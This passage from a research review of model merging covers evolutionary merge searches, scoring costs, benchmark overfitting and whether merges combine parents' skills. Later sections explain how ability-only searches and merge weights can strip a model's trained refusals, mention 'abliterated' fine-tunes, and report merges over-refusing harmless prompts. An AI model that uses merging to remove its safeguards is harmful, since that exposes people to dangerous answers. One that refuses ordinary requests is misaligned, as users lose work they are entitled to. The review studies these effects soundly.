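| DARE with TIES, standard settings | 7 billion | 35.2 | 66.3 |
| Frankenmerging, standard settings | 9 billion | 0.0 | 16.1 |
| Best fine-tune on the 1,069 problems | 7 billion | 43.2 | 55.9 |

The search over proportions made the largest difference. Its merge solved 130 of the 250 problems, while the best parent solved 75. Adding the search over routes made the model larger and solved only eight more problems, which could be chance. A merge of the same three parents using DARE with TIES at standard settings solved 88, so most of the gap between that merge and the evolved one comes from choosing better settings.

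The search chose unusual settings. The three weights were roughly equal and added up to nearly 2, so the merge amplified the parents' changes instead of averaging them. The search also kept a larger share of the Japanese model's changes. Akiba and colleagues suggest this is because the Japanese model's long additional training, on 100 billion tokens (word fragments) of Japanese text, had put more information into its changes.

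The parents' low scores partly reflect the rule about language. WizardMath scored 18.4%, but it solves 83.2% of the GSM8K problems in English. In the route experiments with larger parents, Akiba and colleagues found that the merge often improved on its maths parent by reasoning in Japanese where the parent had reasoned correctly in English. The evolved model therefore became much better at maths in Japanese, but it did not exceed what its maths parent could do in English.

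The result does not seem to be a fluke of one set of parents. Replacing WizardMath with a maths model under a more permissive licence gave 52.4%. With two 13-billion-weight parents that scored 13.2% and 8.0%, searching over proportions produced a model that scored 31.2%. The search also worked fairly well with poor choices of parents. When Akiba and colleagues added models fine-tuned for German, Spanish, biomedicine and other unrelated subjects, the score fell from 50.0% with none to 48.4% with four and 40.8% with eight.

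They also merged Shisa Gamma with the language part of LLaVA 1.6, a model that answers questions about pictures, and left the part that processes images unchanged. On 500 Japanese questions about pictures, the merge scored 19.7 on a measure of overlap with the reference answers, compared with 14.3 for LLaVA. On 50 questions about pictures of Japanese subjects, the merge scored 51.2 and LLaVA scored 41.1.

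### Populations that compete and choose partners

CMA-ES improves a single recipe for a fixed set of parents. Another approach keeps a collection of models and merges them in pairs, so that merged models can become parents in later merges. *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (Abrantes, Lange and Tang, 2025) describes one such search, M2N2, also from Sakana AI.

M2N2 picks two models from its collection, a random mixing share, and a random point at which to split the list of weights. The child takes the chosen share from parent A before the split and the same share from parent B after it. If the share is 0.8, for example, the child gets 80% of its early weights from A and 80% of its later weights from B. The child joins the collection if it does better than the worst model in it. Repeated merging produces many split points, so nobody has to decide in advance which layers belong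 together.

A search like this can fail if all the models in the collection become alike, because merging near-copies produces nothing new. M2N2 prevents this by making models share the credit for each question:

score of a model = sum over questions of [its mark on the question ÷ total marks of all models on the question] × (credit available for the question).

For example, if four models all solve a question worth one point, each gets a quarter of a point. If only one model solves it, that model gets the full point. A model that solves one hard question no other model can solve therefore scores more than a model that solves three questions all four models can solve, and it stays in the collection.

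M2N2 also chooses which models to pair. It picks the first parent by score, then favors a second parent that does well on questions the first gets wrong, with extra weight for questions few models can solve. Abrantes and colleagues call this preference *attraction*.

They tested M2N2 by merging WizardMath with AgentEvol 7B, a model trained to carry out tasks such as shopping on a website.

| Model or method | Maths (%) | Web shopping | Average |
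|---|---|---|---|
| WizardMath 7B (parent) | 74.2 | 0.0 | 37.1 |
| AgentEvol 7B (parent) | 6.3 | 88.9 | 47.6 |
| M2N2 | 40.2 | 86.8 | 63.5 |
| M2N2 without choosing partners | 40.3 | 85.8 | 63.0 |
| M2N2 without split points | 34.3 | 88.0 | 61.2 |
| MAP-Elites | 36.7 | 83.6 | 60.1 |
| CMA-ES | 47.2 | 50.9 | 49.1 |

M2N2's merge had the highest average but lost nearly half of the maths parent's score. Choosing partners added only half a point to the average, which is within the variation between runs, so its benefit for language models is unproven. Split points helped somewhat more. CMA-ES scored low here, so it does not do well on every problem. It had to set 32 mixing shares, one for each layer, with the same 1,000 evaluations as the other methods.

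MAP-Elites in the table is a *quality-diversity* search, which looks for many good models that differ from each other. It sorts models into a grid and keeps the best one in each cell. Abrantes and colleagues used a four-by-four grid of maths accuracy against shopping accuracy. A model that is weak at both tasks can survive if nothing better falls into its cell. They argue that keeping such models wastes effort and that useful kinds of difference are hard to specify in advance, whereas M2N2 needs only a record of which questions each model solves.

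### The cost of scoring

Scoring takes up most of a search's computing time. The search over proportions by Akiba and colleagues tested 1,000 merged models on 1,069 problems each, which required about a million answers. Mencattini, Minut and colleagues (2025) estimate in *MERGE³* that this search would take well over a month on one Nvidia RTX 4090, a high-end gaming graphics card. To test M2N2 on language models, Abrantes and colleagues ran each method for about 24 hours on four H100 data-centre chips.

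The simplest way to save computing is to ask fewer questions. MERGE³ scores each merge on a small random sample and estimates how it would have done on the rest. The estimate uses item response theory, a statistical method that testing organisations use for exams such as the SAT. In its simplest form,

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−αγ + β)),

where γ is the model's ability, β is the question's difficulty, and α is how strongly the question depends on that ability. The parents answer all the questions once, which gives their abilities. MERGE³ then assumes that the merge's ability is a blend of the parents' abilities and uses the sample to estimate the proportions. If the parents have abilities 2 and 0 and the blend is half and half, the merge has ability 1. On a question with α = 1 and β = 0.5, its chance of success is about 62%. The predicted chances fill in for the questions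 the merge never answered.

This cut the computing needed for scoring about fifty-fold, from roughly 4 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations to 8 × 10¹⁶. On Japanese maths, the resulting merge did much better than its parents but worse than the model from the full search by Akiba and colleagues. The assumption about blended abilities may also fail when merging damages a skill that both parents have.

The same group turned its software into a free library. *Mergenetic* (Minut, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) lets users combine 19 search algorithms with six merging methods, and its graphical interface requires no programming. The group recommends at least an RTX 2080, a gaming graphics card from 2018. In a test similar to the Japanese maths experiment, the group used 100 questions to score 175 merges, made in seven rounds of 25. The resulting model was 10 to 20% more accurate than each parent.

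Another way to save computing is to choose each trial more carefully. *Bayesian optimisation* fits a statistical model to the scores so far, then uses it to predict how well untried recipes will do and how uncertain each prediction is. It next tries the recipe that seems most worth testing, because its predicted score is either high or very uncertain. *Checkpoint Merging via Bayesian Optimization in LLM Pretraining* (2024) was an early paper to use this method, combining snapshots from a model's pretraining.

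Agarwal, Bonagiri and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Model Merging*, used Bayesian optimization to merge separate models for following instructions, maths and coding. They looked for the set of merges that couldn't get better at one skill without getting worse at another, so that a user could choose a trade-off afterwards. Each search took 100 steps after a few starting recipes, and it found a better set than random search in 11 of 12 comparisons. Random search did about as well when only one mixing share had to be set. With eight settings and three Llama models, the Bayesian search's set scored more than twice as high overall as random search's.

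This is good evidence that guided search beats random search when there are many settings, although the guided searches also tried 4 to 18 more recipes than the random ones. Agarwal and colleagues did not compare their method with CMA-ES or any other evolutionary algorithm. Bayesian optimisation may take less computation, since 100 trials is a tenth of the number Akiba and colleagues used, but the two experiments had different models and goals. In *Surrogate Benchmarks for Model Merging Optimization*, Akizuki, Kudo and colleagues (2025) built predictors that estimate a merge's score from its settings, which would let researchers compare search algorithms without making and testing thousands of real merges.

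### What the score leaves out

An evolutionary search compares merges only by their scores. If the score counts only solved maths problems, two merges that solve the same number rank equally, even if only one still refuses to help make a weapon. If the merge that no longer refuses solves one more problem, it ranks higher. The person who chooses the score decides which abilities the search protects, and a search that scores ability alone can unintentionally produce a merge that responds safely less often than its parents.

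Abilities that the search doesn't score can survive or decline as a side effect, so anyone who needs a particular ability has to test for it. In the Japanese maths experiment, the merge from the search over proportions improved overall on the nine general tests of Japanese. But on the test of whether one sentence follows from another, it scored 65.7 against the Japanese parent's 72.1, and the model from both searches scored 50.3. Abrantes and colleagues merged image generators and scored them only on Japanese captions, and the merge still responded well to English ones. Akiba and colleagues note that their work did not include alignment, meaning training to make a model behave as intended, and that their merges sometimes produced incoherent answers.

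Mergenetic accepts custom scoring rules and includes algorithms that handle several goals at once. Users could therefore score refusals alongside maths, though this only helps if they want to keep the refusals.

### Overfitting to the test

The fewer questions a test has, the more luck inflates the winner's score. Suppose 175 merges would each get 50% of all possible questions right, and their successes on a given test are independent. If each answers 20 questions, the best will typically score about 80%. With 1,069 questions, the best will score about 54%. Real merges of the same parents tend to solve the same questions, which reduces the effect, but luck still matters much more on a small test.

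Researchers therefore test the winning merge on questions that the search never used, as Akiba and colleagues did. Agarwal and colleagues used 30% of each benchmark for the search and the other 70% for the final comparison. Mencattini and colleagues also checked for overfitting by running their search on an Italian model merged with itself, which brought no improvement. This is limited evidence, because averaging a model with itself in any proportions gives back the same model, so the search may have had little room to overfit.

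New questions don't solve the problem if a parent model was already trained on them. Akiba and colleagues first planned to score their merges on translations of GSM8K's training questions, but open maths models had been trained on those questions, so the scores were inaccurate. They switched to questions from the test set. Abrantes and colleagues used 1,319 of the training questions to score their merges, so the maths part of their score may have rewarded memorised answers. Their final results came from separate test questions.

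Public leaderboards make both problems worse, because people can keep merging the top models and submitting the results. In 2024 an experiment called Automerger automated this by picking two models at random from the top 20 on the Open LLM Leaderboard and merging them with SLERP or with DARE and TIES. The best of the merged models could enter the top 20 and be merged again. Akiba and colleagues predicted that such merges would overfit the leaderboard's tests, though they did not measure this. If one of the original models had trained on the test questions, its descendants could inherit the memorized answers, and their higher scores would make them more likely to be merged again. Holding back part of the same benchmark would not reveal this, because the original model could have trained on that part too. A more reliable check is to test the merge on questions written after all of its ancestors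 were trained.

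## Do merged models gain abilities from several parents?

Merged models usually keep most of their parents' abilities, and a merge of several fine-tunes often scores slightly higher than the base model. The evidence that a merge can beat its best parent is weaker, except on tasks that need skills from both parents at once.

These are three separate claims, and a merge can meet one and fail another. Suppose a base model and two fine-tunes get these scores on a maths test and a coding test:

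| | Maths (%) | Coding (%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Maths specialist | 80 | 40 | 60 |
| Coding specialist | 45 | 75 | 60 |
| Merge of the two specialists | 72 | 68 | 70 |

The merged model beats the base model on both the maths and coding tests, but reaches only about 90% of the specialist's score in each subject. Its average across the two tests is higher than either parent's, which researchers call *constructive interference*.

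The figure of 90% overstates how much of the specialist's training the merge keeps, because the base model already reaches about 63% of the maths specialist's score. A stricter measure is the share of the specialist's improvement over the base model that survives, which for maths is (72 − 50) / (80 − 50), or 73%.

### Keeping the parents' skills

He, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *MergeBench*, trained their own specialists, because public fine-tunes vary in quality and often mix several skills. They started from eight versions of Llama and Gemma with 2 to 9 billion weights. From each one they made five specialists, in following instructions, maths, understanding several languages, coding and safety. They then merged each set of five with eight methods and scored every merge by

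normalised performance = average over the five skills of (merge's score ÷ specialist's score).

The best method on this measure was Localize-and-Stitch, which finds the small part of each task vector that matters most for its skill and adds only those changes to the base. Task arithmetic and TIES came in the middle, while DARE tended to do worse, especially on the larger models. Merging scored higher on stronger base models, but the measure favours them, because a base model that is already good at maths gets a high ratio even if the merge adds nothing.

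He and colleagues also trained single models on the data for all five skills together. These models beat the merges on the five skills when the skills didn't conflict and had similar weight in training. The merges often did better on general tests outside the five skills.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains*, give figures for each skill. The researchers, from Fudan University and the Chinese company Tencent, trained specialists by reinforcement learning, in which a program checks the model's answers and the training makes correct ones more likely. They made five specialists from each of two Qwen3 models, one with 4 billion weights and one with 8 billion. They then added the five task vectors to the base at a scale of 0.6. These are some of the results for the smaller model:

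| Test | Base | Specialist in that subject | Merge | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (competition maths) | 53.1 | 58.4 | 61.6 | 160% |
| GPQA-Diamond (advanced science) | 57.2 | 62.2 | 63.4 | 124% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (coding) | 59.6 | 63.7 | 63.9 | 105% |
| BFCL v3 (using software tools) | 63.9 | 72.2 | 71.8 | 95% |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 30.3 | 49.0 | 41.0 | 57% |
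| Average of all eight tests | 57.0 | 63.9 | 63.7 | 97% |

The merge lost almost nothing on average, but it lost more than 40% of the gain on IFBench. The results for the larger model were similar. Its merge averaged 53.7, compared with 53.8 for the specialists. It beat the maths specialist by 3.4 points on AIME 2026 and kept about two thirds of the gain on IFBench.

Wu and colleagues attribute the differences to how closely the subjects are related. Training on maths raised the science score by about 5 points, nearly as much as training on science did. The task vectors for maths, science and coding also pointed in similar directions, so adding them reinforced their shared changes. The task vectors for following instructions and using tools were nearly perpendicular to the rest, so the other vectors didn't make up for their reduction to 60% strength. This fits the result on IFBench but doesn't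 explain why the merge kept 95% of the gain in using tools.

The same study compared merging with two other ways of producing one model that covers five subjects, a single reinforcement-learning run on all the data and distillation from the five specialists. The three methods' average scores differed by at most 1.4 points, but the largest gap on a single test was 8.6 points. Merging took only minutes once the specialists were trained, but the single run used about 60% as much computing as training the specialists.

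All three methods made the model more reliable without widening the range of problems it could solve. Wu and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each AIME problem and counted the problem as solved if any of them was right. By this measure, the merged model did no better than the base model. If the base model solves a problem in 10% of its attempts, it has a 1 − 0.9³², or about 97%, chance of solving it at least once in 32 attempts. Training that raises the 10% to 60% helps a user who asks once, but the base model could already find the answer.

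*Can One Adapted Model Do It All?* (2026) found that, on customer-support tasks, merges of several specialists did not match one model trained on all the tasks, and going from three specialists to four did not raise the average score. Merging a single specialist with its own base was more useful, because it restored some of the ability lost in specialist training. On public datasets, a merge with a 70% specialist share averaged 58.1 on the specialist's own tasks and 23.3 on other tasks. With a 50% share, the scores were 57.1 and 27.5. With a 30% share, the score on the specialist's own tasks dropped to 49.7, while the score on other tasks rose only to 29.6.

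Some pairs of specialists merge badly, and it may be possible to predict which. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a test of 39 pairs. In some, the parents had learned contradictory conventions, as if one wrote the day first in dates and the other the month first. In others, the parents had trained for longer on different tasks, or had shared training data without any conflict. The researchers measured how much accuracy each merge lost compared with giving every task to the parent that specialised in it.

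The loss tracked how often the two parents confidently gave different answers to the same questions before merging. Measures computed from the parents' weights did not usefully predict it. This seems at odds with Wu and colleagues' finding that the angles between task vectors reflect which subjects help each other. The two studies may have measured different things, since two models can have similar changes to their weights and still contradict each other on a particular convention. With only 39 pairs, the differences between individual predictors were not statistically significant.

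Further training can make specialists easier to merge. *Learning Not To Interfere* (2026) adapted the Llama and Gemma specialists from MergeBench before merging them, which raised the average score of all five merging methods tested. The best merges scored 102.9 for Llama and 104.6 for Gemma, on a scale where the specialists score 100. A merge can average above 100 without beating every specialist. For example, a merge that scored 30% higher than the specialist on one skill, 15% lower on another and the same on the other three would average 103.

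### Beating the base model

Hitit and colleagues ran the broadest test of whether merging public fine-tunes improves on their base. They used four base models, Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 8B, with twelve fine-tunes of each from Hugging Face. For every base they drew 15 random sets each of two, four, six, eight and ten fine-tunes, and also merged all twelve, for a total of 76 merges per base and method. They scored every merge by its average accuracy on 16 standard tests.

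The table shows average results for the four bases. The last five columns give the difference from the base model's accuracy, in percentage points.

| Models merged | Task arithmetic merges that beat the base | Task arithmetic | TIES | Model Stock | TSV-Merge | Iso-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49% | −0.02 | +0.11 | +0.02 | −1.41 | −0.47 |
| 4 | 88% | +0.50 | +0.14 | +0.06 | −1.75 | −1.23 |
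| 6 | 100% | +0.74 | +0.18 | +0.09 | −2.04 | −1.97 |
| 8 | 100% | +0.87 | +0.17 | +0.10 | −2.00 | −2.70 |
| 10 | 100% | +0.93 | +0.17 | +0.11 | −2.14 | −3.73 |
| 12 | 100% | +1.02 | +0.13 | +0.13 | −2.36 | −5.36 |

Only 25% of the individual fine-tunes beat their base model, and on average they scored 1.11 points below it. Merging two with task arithmetic brought the average back to about the base model's level, and merging more raised it further. The gain is consistent but small. The 100% figure for twelve models rests on only four merges, one for each base. The sets of ten aren't 15 independent trials, because any two of them share at least eight fine-tunes.

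Task arithmetic in this study amounted to plain averaging, because the software divided the sum of the task vectors by their number. The task vectors were also nearly perpendicular to each other. The average of N perpendicular vectors of equal length is 1/√N as long as each one, or 71% for two models and 29% for twelve. Merging more models should therefore have kept the result closer to the base and passed on less of each fine-tune's damage. When Hitit and colleagues turned off the division, so that the changes added up, accuracy fell quickly as the scale rose.

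TIES and Model Stock also stayed close to the base model. Hitit and colleagues ran TIES at a scale of 0.1 because larger values lowered its accuracy. They chose this scale using the same tests as in the final comparison, which should have favoured TIES, but TIES still gained much less than task arithmetic.

The two subspace methods in the table, TSV-Merge and Iso-C, got worse as models were added. With all twelve fine-tunes of Llama 3.1 8B, Iso-C scored 8.84 points below the base. These methods assume that every parent has a distinct and well-defined task, which isn't true of a random set of public fine-tunes. They also moved the weights much further from the base than the other methods, and Hitit and colleagues suggest that this took the merges out of the base model's loss basin. A third subspace method, Subspace Boosting, strengthens the weaker patterns in a merged task vector. Combined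 with task arithmetic, it lost 4.52 points with two models and gained 1.07 with twelve, almost no improvement on task arithmetic alone.

These results provide little evidence about whether merging combines specialist skills. The 16 tests are mostly multiple-choice questions about science, medicine, everyday physics and common sense. The 48 fine-tunes include a model for controlling household devices, an Italian version of Llama and models for searching the web, and none of the tests measures those skills. A merge could lose all of them and still raise its average score by a point. In a merge of twelve fine-tunes, each one's changes have a twelfth of their original strength, which may be too little to keep a narrow skill.

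A smaller experiment in the same study comes closer. For both Qwen3 models, Hitit and colleagues merged three medical fine-tunes, then three maths fine-tunes, then all six together. With Qwen3 8B, the merge of six scored nearly as well as the medical merge on medical questions and the maths merge on maths, so adding specialists from an unrelated field did little harm. This experiment also used multiple-choice questions, which don't require a model to work through a long calculation or examine a patient's case step by step.

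### Beating the best parent

Hitit and colleagues also report that task arithmetic often beat the best individual fine-tune for three of the four base models. When four models were merged, 80% of the Llama 3.2 3B merges and all the merges for both Qwen bases beat the best fine-tune. For these three bases, every merge of six or more models did. For Llama 3.1 8B, no merge of four or more models beat the best fine-tune, and even the merge of all twelve was 0.58 points behind.

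The figures behind this claim are inconsistent. Hitit and colleagues report that the best Qwen3 4B fine-tune averages 54.5, below the base model's 55.3, but also that a quarter of the Qwen3 4B fine-tunes beat the base and 75% beat the "best" one. These figures can't all be correct if they use the same average. The true best fine-tune must have scored more than 55.3, and the merge of all twelve scored about 56.2, so it isn't clear which was better. Some fine-tunes also beat the supposed best one for each of the other three bases. The study therefore shows that merging many fine-tunes improves on the base, but leaves open whether it produces constructive interference.

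The more convincing cases come from tasks that need two skills at once. The Japanese maths merge by Akiba and colleagues, for example, had parents that were good at either Japanese or maths. *Model Merging* (2026) reports the same pattern in four languages. Evolutionary searches combined an English maths model with versions of Mistral-7B fine-tuned for Romanian, Dutch, German or Japanese. The merges were 10 to 20% more accurate than both parents on maths problems translated into the matching language.

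A merged model can outperform both parents on tasks that need both their skills, even if it is worse than each parent at that parent's own skill. Suppose solving a maths problem in Dutch requires understanding the question and then calculating correctly, and that success at one doesn't affect success at the other. A Dutch parent that understands 95% of the questions and gets 20% of the calculations right solves 0.95 × 0.2, or 19%, of the problems. A maths parent that understands 40% and calculates correctly 90% of the time solves 36%. A merge that understands 85% and calculates correctly 75% of the time solves about 64%.

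Merging closely related parents can produce a smaller gain of the same kind. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, the merged model beat the maths specialist at maths because training in science and coding had also improved reasoning. Klagges and colleagues cite a TIES merge of DeepSeek's maths and coding models that outperformed both parents on reasoning tests.

### The DeepSeek Chimeras

Most merging experiments use models with fewer than 10 billion weights. DeepSeek-R1T-Chimera, which combines R1's routed experts with the rest of V3-0324, has 671 billion. Klagges and colleagues built it at the Munich company TNG Technology Consulting, which released it in late April 2025.

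DeepSeek-R1T-Chimera was meant to combine R1's accuracy with shorter answers, and this seemed to work. TNG Technology Consulting described the model as apparently as smart as R1 while using 40% fewer output tokens (*Release of DeepSeek-R1T-Chimera*, 2025). Users pay for each token and wait for it, so this is a practical gain even if the merge solves no additional problems. It is not constructive interference, because the merge roughly matched the accuracy of its better parent rather than exceeding it.

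Klagges and colleagues had first tried many mixtures of the two parents. They scored each by its average result on AIME 2024, a set of competition maths problems, and MT-Bench, in which another language model grades answers to conversational questions. All the mixtures worked, and scores generally rose gradually as R1's share increased. As they limited the merge to the tensors that differed most between the parents, the answers became shorter, but the score fell only once R1's routed experts began to drop out. They therefore supposed that the routed experts carried most of R1's reasoning ability, and used them to build the Chimera.

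One behaviour, however, changed abruptly with the R1 share. R1 writes its reasoning between an opening marker and a closing marker, and V3-0324 does not. Klagges and colleagues started every answer with the opening marker and counted how often the model wrote the closing one. Merges usually wrote it if their R1 share was 0.504 or more, and generally did not if it was smaller. Answer length also rose steeply near an equal mix.

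A small change in weights can have such an effect because a language model chooses each word from many candidates. If two candidates are almost equally likely, the change can alter which one is more likely, and everything the model writes afterwards may differ. Somebody who tests a merge with a 49% share of R1 therefore can't assume that one with 51% will behave the same way.

The claim that the Chimera matched R1 came from its maker, TNG, which reported results on only three benchmarks: AIME 2024, MT-Bench and the coding benchmark BigCodeBench. TNG's later figures are less favourable. They appear in *DeepSeek TNG R1T2 Chimera*, Hugging Face's copy of the model card for R1T2, a successor that TNG released in July 2025. R1T2 has a third parent, R1-0528, DeepSeek's improved version of R1.

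| Test | V3-0324 | R1 | R1-0528 | First Chimera | R1T2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 59.4 | 79.8 | 91.4 | 74.7 | 82.3 |
| AIME 2025 (maths) | 49.6 | 70.0 | 87.5 | 58.3 | 70.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 68.4 | 71.5 | 81.0 | 72.0 | 77.9 |
| Aider Polyglot (coding) | 44.9 | 52.0 | 71.6 | 48.4 | 64.4 |
| Vectara (rate of made-up statements, lower is better) | 8.0 | 14.3 | 7.7 | not given | 5.5 |

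The first Chimera scored below R1 on three of the four ability tests, including AIME 2025, where it was almost 12 points lower. TNG acknowledges in the model card that this gap is larger than it first published. R1T2 scored higher than R1 on three of the four tests, equalled it on the other, and ran about 20% faster. It scored below R1-0528 on all four but ran more than twice as fast.

R1T2 beat all three parents only on the rate of made-up statements. This single result is weak evidence for constructive interference, especially because TNG tested its own models but took most of the parents' scores from published results, so differences in how the tests were run could explain part of the gap.

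The Chimeras nevertheless found users. Klagges and colleagues reported that the first one processed close to 5 billion tokens a day on the hosting service Chutes in late May 2025. No provider has served it since 18 February 2026 on OpenRouter, a site that connects users to model providers, according to the site's listing *DeepSeek R1T Chimera* (2025). Anyone who has downloaded the weights can still run it.

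### Merging inside AI companies

Some developers merge models to build their own releases, as Liquid AI did for its LFM2 models. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) describes how Cohere trained several specialist models separately for Command A and averaged their weights. This lets teams work in parallel and use the training method that suits each skill. The company can also change the balance between skills later, without retraining, by adjusting each specialist's share of the average.

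Merging is rarely the last step in training. *Aryabhata 2* warns that merged models may behave inconsistently and often need more alignment training to become coherent. *Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking* (2025) is a report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company Meituan. Its developers trained separate specialists in science and maths, in coding, and in carrying out tasks with software tools, then merged the three and ran a final stage of general reinforcement learning. They say that the merged model came close to the best possible trade-off between the three skills. It is hard to tell how much the merge contributed to the released model's abilities, because the final training may have repaired some of the damage from merging.

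Merging can also help train a different model. Hitit and colleagues cite the Granite embedding models, whose developers merged models trained towards different goals and used the merged model as a teacher for distillation.

Merging is not always the best choice. Klagges and colleagues cite a comparison by the developers of Kimi k1.5, who wanted a reasoning model that gave shorter answers. Penalising long answers during training produced a more efficient model than merging a model that reasoned at length with one that reasoned briefly. Another group used merging to shorten the answers of models with 14 and 32 billion weights, but had trouble preserving their reasoning ability. The Chimera may have avoided this problem because its design let TNG take R1's experts whole and leave the rest of the model unchanged.

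### Dangerous abilities

None of these experiments measured whether a merge could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer system. The closest were ordinary tests of coding, advanced science and the use of software tools. These skills are also useful to an attacker, but a higher score on a coding benchmark doesn't show that a model can find and exploit a new security flaw. Some of the safeguard studies in the next section also tested their merges on biology questions, which measure knowledge of the subject, not the ability to misuse it.

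The results on ordinary skills tentatively suggest that a merge of weak models is unlikely to become dangerous through merging alone, since most merges stay near the level of their parents. Merging also did not widen the range of AIME problems a model could solve, but the specialists in that test had learned by reinforcing answers the base could already produce. A fine-tune trained on text new to the base, such as technical papers, may contain knowledge the base lacks, and a merge could inherit it.

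Tasks that need several skills are more worrying. If one fine-tuned model is good at the relevant chemistry and another is good at planning and carrying out long tasks, their merge might be able to do something that neither parent can. The translated maths problems show that this can happen with harmless skills, but none of the experiments described here has shown it with dangerous ones. The gain might also be smaller for tasks with many steps, because small losses of reliability at each step add up.

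At least five of the 48 fine-tunes that Hitit and colleagues merged are labelled "abliterated", meaning that somebody has removed most of the model's tendency to refuse requests. Each base model had at least one among its twelve fine-tunes, so every merge of all twelve included one. The 16 tests did not include harmful requests, so the scores don't show whether those merges still refused them. *Model Merging* lists the safety evaluation of merged models as an open problem.

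A direct test would run a merge, its base and all its parents on the same dangerous-capability evaluation, with many attempts per task. If the merge succeeded where every parent had failed in dozens of attempts, merging would have added an ability. If it only succeeded more often than its parents, merging would have made an existing ability more reliable, which could still matter to an attacker who gets only a few tries.

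## Do safeguards survive merging?

Trained refusals usually survive merging only in part. How much survives depends on the parent models, their proportions, and whether anybody measures safety when choosing those proportions. Some merges refuse harmful requests almost as reliably as their safest parent, while others answer more of them than their least safe parent does.

Researchers usually test a model's safeguards by sending it a fixed list of harmful requests and having a second AI model, called a classifier, label each answer safe or harmful. The share labelled safe is the *safe-response rate*. Most safe answers are refusals, but a harmless or muddled answer counts too.

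### Merging a safe model with less safe specialists

In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) were, to their knowledge, the first to measure how merging affects refusals. They merged general chat models that had learned to refuse with specialist models that had mostly lost this behavior or never had it. They sent each model 1,733 harmful prompts from a public dataset and used Meta's classifier Llama Guard 2 to judge the answers.

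The experiments used three sets of parent models. The first paired the chat version of Llama 3 8B with the biomedical model OpenBioLLM. The second paired the chat version of Mistral 7B with MAmmoTH, a science and maths specialist, and the third added WizardMath to the second set. The table shows the results of merging each set with TIES.

| | Llama 3 and OpenBioLLM: safe responses (%) | Biology score (%) | Mistral and MAmmoTH: safe responses (%) | Science score (%) | Three parents: safe responses (%) |
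|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model (parent) | 97.9 | 68.9 | 91.5 | 49.6 | 91.6 |
| Specialist (parent) | 48.3 | 71.8 | 64.8 | 53.1 | 80.0 and 65.0 |
| Settings tuned by hand | 89.3 | 74.1 | 72.7 | 53.7 | 76.5 |
| Search scored on ability alone | 79.8 | 73.2 | 61.6 | 52.0 | 49.1 |
| Search scored on ability and safety | 96.0 | 73.6 | 78.1 | 54.2 | 76.6 |

The hand-tuned merge of Llama 3 and OpenBioLLM beat both parents on biology. It also gave harmful answers to 10.7% of the prompts, about five times as many as Llama 3.

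The study's subtitle, "One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch", is too strong for the hand-tuned merges, which all scored between their parents on safety, but it fits the ability-only searches better. With Mistral and MAmmoTH, the search produced a merge slightly less safe than MAmmoTH. With three parents, the merge scored about 16 points below the least safe parent. In both pairs, the hand-tuned merge also scored higher than the search's merge in the specialist subject.

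Part of the problem was that the parent models had written the questions used for scoring. When Hammoud and colleagues used real exam questions for the Llama 3 pair, the merge from the ability-only search gave safe responses 89.7% of the time instead of 79.8%, and its biology score rose slightly. The merging method also mattered. With SLERP on the same pair, the ability-only search produced a merge that gave 86.0% safe responses, compared with 82.3% for hand-tuning.

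A short calculation suggests how a merge can end up less safe than all its parents. Llama 3's chat version and OpenBioLLM are both fine-tunes of the plain Llama 3 8B, θ₀. Let *s* be the change from the chat training, which includes the refusals, and *b* the change from the biomedical training. Hammoud and colleagues used the chat model as the base, so the specialist's task vector is *b* − *s*. Adding it at scale λ gives

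θ₀ + *s* + λ(*b* − *s*) = θ₀ + (1 − λ)*s* + λ*b*.

At a scale of 0.3, the merge keeps 70% of the chat training. At a scale of 1, it keeps none. With two specialists from the same ancestor, the merge is

θ₀ + (1 − λ₁ − λ₂)*s* + λ₁*b*₁ + λ₂*b*₂.

With scales of 0.7 and 0.8, the share of *s* is −0.5, so the merge subtracts half of the chat training, much as Ilharco and colleagues subtracted toxicity. A score that measures only ability does not penalise such scales, and in the Japanese maths experiment the weights found by the search added up to nearly 2.

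This can't be the whole explanation. The formula ignores TIES's trimming, and another method, LM-Cocktail, doesn't use subtraction. It weights each parent by how well it answers some example questions, and the weights add up to one. Its ability-only merge of the three models still scored 62.3%, a little below the worst parent. A merged model can therefore lose refusals that all its parents have, perhaps because the specialists' other changes interfere with whatever triggers a refusal.

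### When the refusals win

A July 2026 experiment gave nearly the opposite result. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of Gemma 3 1B, a small chat model from Google. One copy learned to rate how harmful medical prompts were, from 0 to 3. The other learned to refuse *jailbreaks*, harmful requests worded to get round a model's refusals. The researchers then merged the two copies in equal shares.

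| Model | Correct harm grades (%) | Jailbreaks refused (%) | Harmless prompts answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.3 | 28.7 | 92.9 |
| Grading parent | 77.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Refusal parent | 0.8 | 88.0 | 73.8 |
| Averaging | 12.7 | 81.1 | 81.0 |
| SLERP | 12.9 | 81.2 | 80.5 |
| TIES | 0.6 | 82.2 | 74.3 |
| DARE with TIES | 0.8 | 85.3 | 72.9 |

All four merges kept most of the refusals and almost none of the grading. They also refused between 19% and 27% of harmless prompts, compared with 7% for the original Gemma. This over-refusal came from the refusal parent, which already refused 26% of harmless prompts, and averaging reduced it somewhat.

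The loss of grading is harder to interpret, because the merges may have stopped giving grades without losing the ability to tell which prompts are more harmful. Every merge scored well below the 25% expected from guessing among four equally common grades. The original Gemma scored 0.3%, which suggests that a model gets most of these questions wrong by not replying with a grade in the expected form.

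### Size and direction of the changes

Choudhary and colleagues attribute their result to the difference in size between the parents' task vectors. In every layer, the refusal parent's vector was four to five times as long as the grading parent's. The two were almost exactly perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.011, so the training runs hadn't changed the weights in opposite directions.

TIES favours the larger task vector both when it trims small changes and when it resolves sign conflicts. It chose the refusal parent's sign in 73.5% of those conflicts.

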